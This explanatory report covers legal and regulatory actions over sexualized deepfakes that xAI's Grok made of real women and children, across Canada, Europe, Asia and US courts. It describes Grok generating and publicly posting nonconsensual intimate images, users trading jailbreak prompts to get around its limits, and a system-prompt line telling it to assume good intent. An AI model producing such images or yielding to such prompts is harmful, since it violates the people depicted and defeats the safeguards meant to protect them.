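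The companies described those measures more favorably to him than X had to the public. They said they had blocked sexualized deepfakes on the public Grok account on January 8 and extended the block to X's own tools, the app and the website for every user on January 14. That is hard to reconcile with the Post's finding that people in the United States could still make such pictures in the app afterward.

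In March, X Corp. told Dufresne that "unwanted sexual content violations by Grok" had fallen by about half. He objected that nobody could tell what total had been halved. His report also cites a later measurement by AI Forensics, in which close to 10% of sampled images showed people in minimal attire by January 13 and 14, down from more than half around the new year. AI Forensics measured the share of images, not the number of violations, so the two figures can't be compared directly, but its results suggest that much of the decline came before X announced its block on January 14.

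#### What the companies agreed to do

Dufresne recommended that the companies suspend Grok Imagine everywhere until they could show that their safeguards worked. They refused, saying that their newer measures made a suspension unnecessary.

The companies disputed Dufresne's conclusions but accepted his other recommendations. They committed to yearly independent audits of the safeguards, to documenting how they look for sexualized deepfakes before anyone complains, and to quarterly reports with statistics. Several of these commitments had a six-month deadline, in mid-December 2026. Dufresne recorded the complaint as well-founded but unresolved because the companies had described their safeguards without demonstrating that they worked.

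In its news release, the Privacy Commissioner of Canada (2026) noted that current law gives Commissioner Dufresne no power to issue orders. Dufresne renewed his call for that power and for the ability to impose financial penalties. The companies could therefore reject his most important recommendation without risking a fine from him. The promised statistics may still be valuable, especially on private use.

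### Data protection in Britain and Ireland

The UK Information Commissioner's Office opened formal investigations of both X and xAI on February 3, the same day Ofcom said it had no authority over xAI. Data protection law thus lets Britain examine the app's maker as well as the platform. The investigations are examining whether the companies handled personal data lawfully when Grok used people's photographs.

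Ireland's Data Protection Commission opened a similar inquiry that month under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. The inquiry concerns four articles, which cover the basic principles of data use, the legal grounds for it, privacy protection in product design, and advance assessment of risky uses. Dufresne examined many of the same issues in Canada. His reasoning does not bind the Irish or British regulators, but they will probably face the same argument that users, not the companies, decided how to use the photographs.

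People shown in the images can also sue without waiting for a regulator. On June 3 the British member of parliament Jess Asato brought a claim for misuse of private information over fake sexualized images of her that users made with Grok.

### The criminal investigation in Paris

French prosecutors were already investigating X over alleged manipulation of its algorithms and fraudulent extraction of data when the images appeared. On January 2, two members of parliament, Arthur Delaporte and Éric Bothorel, complained to the prosecutors about thousands of sexual deepfakes. The prosecutors added the complaint to the existing case, according to the Hungarian news report *Franciaország nyomozást indít az AI által lemeztelenített nők deepfake-jei ügyében* from itmania.hu. They noted that the offense carries up to two years in prison and a €60,000 fine. French ministers also reported Grok's content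 to prosecutors on January 2.

On February 3, French police searched X's Paris office with Europol, the EU's police agency. Indonesia Tribune's *Police Raid X Offices in Paris, Summon Elon Musk* (2026), relaying a report by Deutsche Welle, lists subjects of the investigation besides the sexualized images, including Holocaust denial by Grok and the promotion of far-right content.

Prosecutors summoned Musk and Linda Yaccarino, X's former chief executive, to a hearing on April 20, but Musk did not attend. The prosecutor's office said his absence would not stop the investigation, and on May 7 it passed the case to investigating judges, who have wider powers. According to Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026), the prosecutor asked the judges to place Musk, Yaccarino and three of the companies under formal investigation. The judges could summon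 them for this purpose and issue a warrant if they failed to appear.

Formal investigation is a serious step in French law, but it comes before any decision to hold a trial. *Elon Musk* (Noude, 2026) reported in late August that Johanna Brousse, who heads the cybercrime section of the Paris prosecutor's office, was still calling, in a book due out in September, for a formal investigation of Musk.

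The Paris case also deals more directly with Musk's motives than any other foreign proceeding. Vergnolle links to a March 2026 report in Le Monde that prosecutors suspected Musk of encouraging the deepfake controversy to inflate X's value. That suspicion goes well beyond the Post's evidence, and the French authorities have not yet had to prove it in court.

By March 3, police in Ireland had 244 investigations involving Grok, about half of them related to child sexual abuse material. Irish law on harassment and child pornography may allow police to prosecute the people who made or shared the images, regardless of any action against the companies.

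### The countries that blocked Grok

Indonesia became the first country to block Grok, on January 10. Its communications minister, Meutya Hafid, called nonconsensual sexual deepfakes a serious violation of human rights and dignity. Malaysia followed a day later. The Philippines blocked Grok on January 16, citing its laws against child pornography and cybercrime. European and British regulators were still opening their cases during this time.

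None of the blocks lasted long:

- The Philippines restored access on January 21, after five days. xAI had committed to removing specific tools to address child safety.
- Malaysia restored it on January 23, after 12 days, when X said it had added safety measures.
- Indonesia restored it on February 1, after 22 days, more than two weeks after X announced its worldwide block on revealing edits.

The governments had little independent evidence that Grok had become safe. In late January, after the Philippines and Malaysia had reopened access, it still complied with most of Reuters' test prompts, although the reporters did not test it in either country.

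How far the national bans changed the company's behavior is unclear. Branch (2026) says in *The Trump Administration's Grok Dilemma* that more comprehensive restrictions emerged only after international scrutiny, formal investigations and the first two bans. The timing partly supports this, because X made its main announcement on January 14. But the companies told the Canadian commissioner that they had begun blocking sexualized edits on Grok's public account on January 8, before any country had cut off access. By January 14, Ofcom had also opened its case and California was starting an investigation, so the bans were one source of pressure among several.

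On January 9, Japan's government summoned representatives of X's Japanese subsidiary and asked for improvements, but a week later it had received no answer. Officials could issue guidance under Japan's AI law, but the law has no explicit penalties for ignoring such guidance.

### New laws and the EU ban on nudification

Britain had passed a law against using AI to create intimate images of someone without consent, but the offense was not yet in force when the wave of sexualized Grok images began. On January 12 the government said it would bring the offense into force that week and that it planned to ban nudification apps. The offense applies to the person who makes the image, whom Ofcom's rules for platforms do not cover. In September, Ofcom (2026) warned technology companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of illegal intimate images and deepfakes.

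Canadian members of parliament widened their criminal-law bill in April. On June 10, the day before Dufresne published his findings, the government introduced a separate bill with safety requirements for social media and AI chatbots. The government has also promised to modernize the privacy law, under which he could not issue orders.

The EU went furthest. Since December 2, 2026, its AI Act has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or nonconsensual sexually explicit and intimate content. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, an analysis by the law firm Cuatrecasas, notes that the European Commission's original proposal in November 2025 did not include the ban. The EU's member governments and the European Parliament added versions of it the following spring. The timing suggests that the Grok affair helped bring about the ban. Michael McNamara, one of the lawmakers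 who led the work, said in the European Parliament's publication *AI Act* that such apps affect "real people, overwhelmingly women".

The ban covers apps that advertise nudification and, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026), systems that a company puts on the market without reasonable safety measures to prevent such content. A general image generator like Grok Imagine could therefore fall under the ban even if its maker never intended it to undress anyone. A dispute would then depend on whether the safeguards were reasonable, and the number of abusive requests that Grok refuses would be important evidence.

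The ban may be harder to apply to bikini edits. Cuatrecasas explains that altering existing material does not count as manipulation if the change neither exposes more of a person's intimate parts nor alters the nature of a sexually explicit act. Replacing a coat with a bikini shows more skin, but it may not expose an intimate part as the law defines it. The Commission has published draft guidelines on how the bans apply and is accepting comments until January 8, 2027.

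Companies that break the ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. National authorities and the EU's AI Office enforce the ban, and individuals can complain or go to court. On the ban's first day, the Commission asked Apple, Google and Meta how they were keeping such apps off their services. *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reported that nine of the biggest nudification sites were still online that day.

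Vergnolle questions whether Europe needed another rule when it had not finished enforcing the DSA. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, argues that removing pictures after the harm is "not nearly enough" and that the law has to stop the tools themselves. The ban also covers makers of AI systems, including those whose products are not part of a social network. But Vergnolle's concern is enforcement, and a ban that takes years to apply would do little for people whose pictures spread within hours.

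### The censorship objection

On January 9 the British prime minister, Keir Starmer, said he wanted "all options to be on the table" against X, including a possible ban. Musk replied the next day that the government wanted "any excuse for censorship" and called it fascist. Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican member of the US Congress, called for sanctions against Britain if it went ahead. The US administration has since pressed European regulators to scale back enforcement of the Digital Services Act (DSA), according to Vergnolle.

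Ofcom responds that it enforces British law for people in Britain. A platform can protect them without stopping users in other countries from seeing the same content, according to the regulator's statement in nen.press' *Ofcom launches investigation into X over Grok sexualised imagery*. This is a good answer to the complaint that Britain wants to decide what Americans may read, but it is less comforting for a woman in London whose altered picture stays visible to her relatives in Texas. Ofcom's answer also leaves open whether British law itself is too restrictive, which is partly why a court must find any block of a site proportionate.

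The objection is strongest against blocking a whole service. When Indonesia blocked Grok, it also cut off people who were using it to translate a letter or check a recipe. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said on January 10 that Canada was not considering a ban on X.

The free speech objection has much less force against a rule that stops a company from sexualizing a private person's photograph, since anyone who wants to criticize that person can still do so in words. Politicians are a harder case. A humiliating picture of a prime minister may be satire, and a filter that blocks every revealing edit of a real person will block some satire too. The Paris investigation raises a wider dispute about speech because it also covers Holocaust denial, which is a crime in France but generally lawful in the United States.

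## Deliberate choice or misuse by users: the dispute in US courts

Most foreign regulators can rule against Musk's companies without deciding why Grok's safeguards were weak, but that question is central to several American plaintiffs' cases. In Virginia's lawsuit, Attorney General Jay Jones argues that "weak safeguards were not a failure but a feature" that helped the companies push a lagging product to tens of millions of people. SpaceXSI, as xAI is now called, blames the users who made the images.

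Silverman (2026), in *Elon Musk’s SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images*, quotes the company's answer, which said that people who tried to make such images knowingly broke its rules and were "working aggressively to circumvent our safeguards". The company said that it promptly tightened the protections when "bad actors" found ways to misuse Grok Imagine, and that it keeps adjusting them as abusers change tactics. It wants the offenders prosecuted.

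Both accounts can be partly true. SC Media's *Class-action lawsuit against X.ai's Grok tool expands with new plaintiffs* (2026) describes the claims of a girl suing as Jane Doe 4, who says that her stepfather used Grok to make more than 7,000 child abuse images from a photo of her at age 11. If so, he is the kind of offender the company describes. But the suit also alleges that he chose Grok because it was less restrictive. A court could hold him responsible and still ask why one man could make so many of these images with a commercial product.

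### The company's defense

Some users did work to get around Grok's limits. Virginia itself alleges that people openly traded "jailbreak" prompts, which are worded to defeat a chatbot's restrictions, and that the companies were slow to respond. Someone who looks up such a prompt presumably knows that the company forbids the result. But a user who replied to a stranger's photo with "put her in a bikini" didn't need a jailbreak. In late January, Reuters reporters got most of the pictures they wanted by describing them, even when they added that the person had not consented.

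The company's statement covers sexual content involving minors and "explicit" images of real people. An image edited to show an adult in a bikini may fall into neither category, so the statement doesn't explain many of the January images.

Whether the company acted promptly depends on the starting date. The companies say they blocked sexualized edits on the public account eleven days after noticing the problem. That may be quick for engineers who have to build and test a new filter over a holiday. But CCDH estimated that Grok made three million sexualized images in almost exactly those days, and the company could have switched off photo editing while it worked. The block came eight months after the first press reports in May 2025, although xAI seems to have added some refusals that spring.

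SpaceXSI also said that classifiers screen every prompt and check every finished image. The companies had told the Canadian commissioner that they filtered both before the wave, so having filters evidently wasn't enough to prevent it. SpaceXSI has not published how many abusive requests its current classifiers catch.

### The three state lawsuits

Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX over the images on November 23, 2026. *Virginia and Oregon sue Musk's SpaceX over Grok's sexual deepfakes* (Stanciuc, 2026) calls these the first such lawsuits by states. New Mexico followed on December 1. All three states had signed the letter that attorneys general sent to xAI in January.

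| State | Court | Legal basis | Penalty sought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia | State court in Richmond | Virginia Consumer Protection Act | $2,500 for each willful violation |
| Oregon | Multnomah County Circuit Court | Unlawful Trade Practices Act | Similar to Virginia's request |
| New Mexico | First Judicial District Court, Santa Fe | Unfair Practices Act and other claims | $5,000 for each willful violation |

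The states are suing mainly under consumer protection law, which forbids businesses from misleading customers or treating them unfairly, so they don't have to prove that anyone at xAI committed the crime of making child abuse material. They are asking the courts to make the companies give up profits from the alleged violations and to prohibit further violations.

Virginia's case depends heavily on what the companies told the public. Jones says in the Virginia Attorney General's Office release *Attorneys General Jones and Rayfield File Suit Against SpaceX* that false reassurances misled millions of Virginians with X accounts into thinking their data and images would be safe. Rankin reports that Virginia calls X's January statements about its new restrictions "false, deceptive or misleading" because people could still make the images in the app and on the website. X can reply that its announcement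 named only the Grok account on X. But several news outlets read the announcement as covering all of Grok, which is some evidence that ordinary users would have too.

The possible penalty depends on what a court counts as one violation. If Virginia proved three misleading statements and the court counted each once, the penalty would be $7,500. If the court instead counted every person misled, and there were a million, the penalty would be $2.5 billion. Virginia has left the number for trial.

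Oregon also alleges misleading statements, and it accuses the companies of failing to disclose known risks and of practices it calls "unconscionable". These additional claims concern what the companies built and did not disclose, so a carefully worded announcement is a weaker defense against them. According to Silverman, Oregon argues that Grok lacked several standard industry protections, including adequate testing before release, filtering of prompts and outputs, and independent evaluations. Since xAI did have filters, the parties will probably argue about whether those filters were adequate.

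#### New Mexico's case against Musk himself

New Mexico also named Musk as a defendant. *New Mexico Sues Elon Musk and xAI Over Grok Images of Children* (Faisal, 2026) lists six claims, including public nuisance, exploitation of children's data, and the unauthorized practice of law and medicine. That last claim has no obvious connection to images, so the state's case against Grok extends beyond the images on X. New Mexico also alleges that the companies designed Grok and X to attract children under 13, with features such as homework help, and trained Grok on photographs people had posted on X without their consent.

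MadRobot's *New Mexico sues Elon Musk and xAI over Grok child abuse images* (2026) quotes the state's allegation that Grok made "dozens" of sexual images of New Mexicans, including real children. The number is much smaller than the national estimates, but it counts only people in one state. A court can examine individual images and the requests behind them, which it cannot do with a figure extrapolated from a sample.

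The state goes further, claiming that if a mother posts a photo of her child and someone asks Grok for a "transparent bikini", Grok will post a realistic nude "no matter how young that individual is". Research from early 2026 doesn't support the claim that Grok always does this. On X, Grok largely ignored requests for bikinis after January 14, and the Delft researchers found successful sexualizing requests in about 3% of image conversations that spring. New Mexico may have later tests, or it may be describing what Grok did at its worst.

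Owning a company does not normally make a person liable for everything it does, so New Mexico will have to connect Musk to the conduct. The state alleges that employees, testers and users repeatedly warned xAI and Musk that Grok tended to produce such material, sometimes without anyone asking for it, and that management dismissed the warnings. Testimony or a message showing that Musk received a specific warning about real people would be better evidence against him than anything in the Post, which reported warnings to unnamed managers. Bot Mutiny's *New Mexico Sues Musk and xAI Over Grok* (2026) points out that the state's announcement does not say when the warnings came. A warning would bear on the decision to put an editing button on other people's photos only if it came before that decision, for example in November 2025.

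New Mexico recently won a similar case against Meta, in which Faisal reports that a jury found the company had willfully violated the same consumer protection law. The verdict shows that the state's lawyers can take such a claim through trial, though it does not bind a jury in the Grok case. The filing has also caused some confusion abroad. The Express Tribune's *Mexico sues Elon Musk, xAI over Grok child sexual abuse material* (2026) names the country in its headline, although the plaintiff is the US state.

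### New evidence, and what repeats the press

The Virginia and Oregon lawsuits draw heavily on investigative journalism, according to Rankin. When a state repeats a newspaper's account of former employees, the evidence still rests on those employees' memories. It becomes stronger only if the employees testify or the state obtains the company's own records. So far the states have added a few things of their own to the reporting.

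Virginia points to Grok's published system prompt, the standing instructions for the model. It told Grok to "assume good intent" and that words such as "teenage" or "girl" do not necessarily imply that someone is underage. This is literally true, since an 18-year-old is a teenager and many people call adult women girls. xAI may have wanted to stop Grok from refusing harmless requests. But if 1,000 people ask for sexual pictures of a "girl" and 50 of them mean a child, a model that assumes good intent will help those 50 too. A more cautious model would refuse the other 950 people or require them to state an adult age.

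The instruction is good evidence of a design choice because it doesn't depend on anyone's memory. Its connection to the January images is less certain, since an instruction to the chatbot may not control the separate filters on uploaded photos. It also concerns how Grok should judge age, and most of the people in the January images were adults.

Oregon cites reports to the CyberTipline, which companies use to notify the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children about suspected child exploitation. xAI and X Corp. filed a combined 116,850 reports in December 2025 and 220,234 the next month, an increase of 88%. The state treats the rise as evidence that Grok's safeguards were poor. But the totals cover every kind of suspected exploitation on X, including old images that users uploaded. A company that searches harder will also report more. A count of the reports about images Grok made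 would be much more useful.

Oregon also alleges that xAI has submitted more than 135,000 reports since 2025 and that fewer than 13,500 were initially actionable, because the rest lacked information that investigators needed. If true, this weakens the company's assurance that it notifies law enforcement, although it doesn't show whether xAI left the information out carelessly or deliberately.

### Baltimore's suit

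Baltimore sued eight months before the states, on March 24, 2026. Insurance Journal (2026) reported that the city's lawyers called it the largest city to sue xAI over deepfakes. The City of Baltimore's *Mayor and City Council of Baltimore v. X Corp* (2026) relies on a local consumer protection ordinance that follows Maryland law. Under that law, a deceptive practice is illegal "whether or not any consumer in fact has been misled". The city therefore doesn't need to find a resident who read X's rules, believed them and then suffered harm.

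Baltimore argues that X and xAI prohibited non-consensual sexual images while their own product was making them. X promised "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation in its rules, and Linda Yaccarino, then X's chief executive, told a US Senate committee in January 2024 that this could include computer-generated images. A parent who reads that X doesn't tolerate such pictures would hardly expect X's own chatbot to post them, even though a rule for users isn't always a promise about the company's own software.

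The city cites no internal documents in its complaint, and it does not cite the Post's February investigation. Its evidence is mostly press coverage and public statements, and some of it is shaky:

- To show what the companies promised about "Spicy" mode, Baltimore quotes a website called grok-imagine.art, which says that the mode does not accept photos of real people. This is neither Grok.com nor xAI's own site. If somebody else runs it, the companies never made that promise.
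- The city says that the New York Times's estimate of 1.8 million images includes men and children, but the Times counted women. Elsewhere in the complaint the city describes the estimate correctly.
- It treats the chatbot's own post about "lapses in safeguards" as an admission by the companies.

These mistakes do not undermine the main claim, which a court can judge from X's actual rules and the images. One example in the complaint also counts against the company's account. In August 2025, a reporter for The Verge found that Grok Imagine made topless videos of Taylor Swift even though the reporter had not asked for nudity or tried to defeat a safeguard.

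### Lawsuits by people in the images

Ashley St. Clair sued xAI in New York on January 15, the day after X announced its restrictions. According to Bloomberg Law's *Ashley St. Clair Sues Elon Musk’s xAI Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026), she alleges that Grok altered real photos of her, some from her childhood, to show her naked and in other sexual contexts. She says she asked publicly and privately for the images to be removed, and that xAI failed to take them down.

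xAI then sued her in Texas. Law360's *X.AI Says Suit Against Mother Of Musk's Child Should Go On* reports the company's argument that she broke its terms of service by suing in New York, and that the dispute belongs in Texas. This is an argument about where a court should hear the case, and it says nothing about whether Grok made the pictures. It could still matter a great deal to other people in the images, for whom a distant court means more expense. The argument would be harder to use against a woman who has never had an account, because she never agreed to the terms.

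The company has already lost a similar argument in California, where women have brought a proposed class action over sexual deepfakes of themselves. Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred* reports that a federal judge refused to pause the case or move it to Texas. In what appears to be the same case, a judge let the women keep their names secret and found their fears of harm and retaliation reasonable, according to Law360's *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says*. Without anonymity, the women might have had to choose between dropping the case and attracting more of the abuse they were suing over.

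Jane Doe 4's class action, which three women began, also names Stability AI, which makes image generators. The plaintiffs claim that Stability AI weakened its safeguards after users complained about them, SC Media reports. In another federal case, Amani Al-Khatahtbeh, founder of the website MuslimGirl.com, alleges that Grok made sexualized images of her, including some that removed her hijab, according to Bot Mutiny. A nudity filter wouldn't catch an image that removes only a headscarf, though she may experience it as being undressed.

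### State investigations and the Minnesota case

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation of xAI on January 14, hours before X announced its block on revealing edits. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Faces California AG Probe Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026) quotes him calling Grok's role "shocking". State AG Report's *AGs Step Up AI Accountability* adds that he sent a cease-and-desist letter and that Arizona's attorney general, Kris Mayes, was also investigating. Virginia's and Oregon's suits against SpaceX over Grok were the first by states, so neither California nor Arizona had sued it by late November.

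Musk's company has also gone to court to challenge Minnesota's law against sexually explicit AI deepfakes, with support from the Trump administration's Justice Department. On September 4, federal judge Donovan Frank refused to block the law, according to Raw Story's *Elon Musk suffers setback in crusade to take on law* (2026). Such a ruling leaves the law in force while the case continues. The challenge is in tension with the company's statement that explicit images of real people have no place in Grok, although the company can oppose a particular law without defending the images.

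### Whose speech is a Grok image?

The companies' best chance of ending some of these cases early may be Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which Congress passed in 1996. It bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information "provided by another information content provider". If a user writes a defamatory post on X, the victim can sue the user but generally not X. Without this rule, a platform with millions of daily posts might have to check each one or shut down.

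The protection does not cover content that the service itself creates. The law defines a content provider as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of the information, so the same picture can have more than one provider.

In a 2008 case against Roommates.com, a housing site, a federal appeals court considered what "development" means. The site required people to state their sex and whether they had children, then used the answers to match them with homes. The court held that Section 230 did not protect this part of the service, because the site had helped create the alleged discrimination. It held that Section 230 did protect an open text box in which users could write whatever they liked.

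The companies can compare Grok's prompt to that open box. They could argue that the user chooses the photo and target and types the words that make the request abusive, while Grok follows instructions like any other editing program. They made a version of this argument in Canada, where they said users bear primary responsibility.

But Roommates.com displayed the comments much as people had written them. Grok generates a realistic body from a few words, including its shape, skin and lighting. Baltimore argues that "Grok itself functions as the creator of these images", which is persuasive given the words "in whole or in part". The user supplies the idea, but the harm comes largely from the convincing picture that the company's model makes.

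xAI's comparison of the public Grok account to "any other user account on X" could also hurt it. Section 230 may protect X Corp. from liability for what other accounts post. If Grok is simply another account, though, then xAI is the account holder that posted the picture. The comparison would help the platform while leaving its sister company exposed.

X's claim to protection may depend on who made the image and who published it. The claim is fairly strong when one user reposts an image that another made elsewhere, and weaker when Grok makes the image and publishes it in a thread. An image that a user makes in the app and then posts falls between the two, because xAI helped create it but the user chose to publish it.

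Plaintiffs can also get around Section 230 by suing over the company's own conduct. Axios' *New Mexico emerges as a hub for kids online safety* (2025) explains the theory in New Mexico's case against Meta, which is that Section 230 doesn't shield the company's design choices because the company makes them itself. Baltimore says its claims arise from how the companies designed, marketed and profited from Grok, and from their statements about safety.

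Accusing a company of false assurances of safety does not always get around Section 230. Law360's *Google Beats Suit Over 'Pig Butchering' App Scams, For Now* describes a proposed class action accusing Google of falsely advertising its app store as safe while it offered fraudulent cryptocurrency apps. A California federal judge found that Section 230 barred the claims, although the plaintiffs may revise and refile them. The states suing over Grok also allege false assurances of safety, so the companies will probably cite rulings like this one. The important difference is that xAI's own model made the Grok pictures, while Google only offered scam apps made by other people.

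None of the rulings reported in the Grok cases decides whether the images are users' content. They concern the place of trial, the plaintiffs' names and Minnesota's law. If a court did treat the images as users' content, claims about misleading statements might survive while claims over the images themselves failed.

### What the Take It Down Act requires

The Take It Down Act makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of a person, including a realistic AI fake, without their consent. The conditions for the offense differ for adults and children, and the maximum prison sentence is two years when the image shows an adult and three when it shows a child.

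The Act also requires platforms that host users' posts to let people request removal. After a valid request, the platform has 48 hours to take the image down and must make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces this duty, which took effect on May 19, 2026. X therefore faced no such deadline when St. Clair and others complained in January, although the criminal ban on publishing already applied.

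The law's definition of an intimate image covers exposed genitals or a woman's exposed nipple, sexually explicit conduct, and sexual fluids on a person's body. An ordinary edit that puts someone in a bikini therefore falls outside it. Baltimore describes a request for "donut glaze" on a child's face, meant to look like semen. A realistic picture of that kind might fall within the definition even if the child is fully dressed.

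A user who knowingly publishes an illegal fake is the easiest person to prosecute. Prosecuting xAI is harder when its automated account posts the picture, because prosecutors would have to show that a person or company knowingly published it. General awareness that Grok sometimes makes such pictures might not be enough. Section 230 would not protect the company here, because it does not apply to federal criminal law.

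The removal duty does little about the private images, since a picture kept on someone's phone has no post to remove. It also does not require a company to stop its product from making such images. These gaps help explain why the states are using general consumer protection laws written long before image generators existed.

### Did the companies deliberately loosen the safeguards?

When Jones calls weak safeguards "a feature", he could mean that xAI chose to allow adult content without expecting it to hurt anyone. He could also mean that xAI knew real people were at risk, that it accepted that risk because it wanted more users, or that it wanted the abuse itself. Each accusation is more serious than the one before, and evidence for one doesn't necessarily prove the next.

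#### Choosing to allow adult content

The evidence for this is strong, and the company hardly disputes it. xAI sold a "Spicy" mode, wrote sexual instructions for its companions and asked its training staff to sign the waiver. Musk said openly that Grok should allow some nudity of imaginary adults. All of this could be part of a lawful business serving adults who want such material.

Jones also says that the companies "stripped out industry-standard safeguards", which implies that Grok once had them. This claim fits the training work, where former employees described how xAI dropped its rule about skipping sexual material. It fits the image tools less well. Musk complained about restrictions on Grok Imagine shortly before the wave, but nobody has publicly shown which restrictions he meant or whether staff then removed them. Much of the evidence is consistent with xAI never having built strong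 protection for photographs of real people.

#### Knowing the risk to real people

By the end of 2025, the companies had ample reason to know about the abuse. Journalists had described it in May, and someone at xAI seems to have responded by tightening the safeguards. In August, the Consumer Federation of America and its partners asked law enforcement to investigate Grok Imagine, citing an xAI employee's statement that it could "do nudity" and "create realistic videos of humans". Safety staff at X also gave warnings, according to the Post's sources.

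The Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office called the users' behavior "all too predictable" when it joined the January letter. That fairly describes what a careful company would have foreseen, but it doesn't show what any particular executive believed. xAI's "low" risk rating for sexualized deepfakes shows that the company had considered the danger, but may have badly underestimated how many people would make them. The evidence therefore shows that xAI knew Grok could harm real people, but not that it knew this would happen on such a scale.

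By the end of January 2026, thirty-five attorneys general had written to xAI, and regulators on several continents had opened cases. The companies can no longer claim surprise, so plaintiffs targeted later have a much simpler argument about what the companies knew.

#### Accepting the risk for growth

The case for deliberate choice is plausible but circumstantial. Musk wanted more users, the companies had received warnings, and they still added an editing button to other people's photographs in December. They left photo editing on after noticing the abuse. Baltimore adds that Musk answered a picture of himself in a bikini with "Perfect" and reacted to users' comments with laughing emojis, which the city calls marketing for the feature.

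The user active seconds metric is the best evidence of pressure for growth, but it explains Grok's flirtatious companions much better than its image tools. For the image tools, the states need to identify another motive, such as more traffic on X or more downloads of the app, and show that someone weighed it against the danger.

These decisions may not have been a calculated trade of people's safety for growth, though that would not excuse the companies. Musk disliked what he regarded as excessive censorship and might have wanted fewer restrictions even if they brought no new users. The safety staff were few and had trouble finding the right people at xAI, so a warning could have had no effect without any executive deciding to ignore it.

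Virginia cites the January paywall as evidence of such a trade, arguing that it "simply made that generation profitable". The paywall is better evidence that xAI was reluctant to give up the feature than that it wanted to make money from the abuse. Charging for a tool that people are abusing does look bad, but the number of images fell sharply after the change, and a company that cared only about traffic would have had little reason to keep most users out.

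Internal records could settle much of this, and the plaintiffs may get them through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit at which each side must hand over relevant documents. A message showing that an executive knew undressing requests were driving traffic and chose to leave editing on would be nearly enough to prove the states' case. The company's defense would be much stronger if the records showed that engineers worked through the holiday to stop the images, with Musk's support.

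#### Intending the abuse

The public evidence does not show that xAI wanted Grok to undress real people without their consent. No document or former employee has described an order to allow it. xAI's policy prohibited pornographic depictions of real people, its tutors had instructions to quarantine child abuse material, and it eventually blocked many of the edits. xAI would have had little reason to take these steps if it wanted the abuse, although it might have written the policy for appearance's sake.

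Musk's posts are the most difficult evidence for the company to explain. By December 31 users were already undressing women in pictures on X with Grok, and he joined the joke with a picture of himself. He may have thought bikini pictures were funny and not considered consent. That would be reckless for the owner of both the chatbot and the network, but it would not mean he wanted strangers to humiliate women and children.

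Most of the government plaintiffs' claims don't require proof that Musk wanted the sexualized images. Baltimore argues that the companies acted willfully because they "knew or should have known" that the law prohibited their conduct. If the courts accept that standard, the plaintiffs could win with evidence of misleading statements and neglected warnings, without proving what Musk intended.
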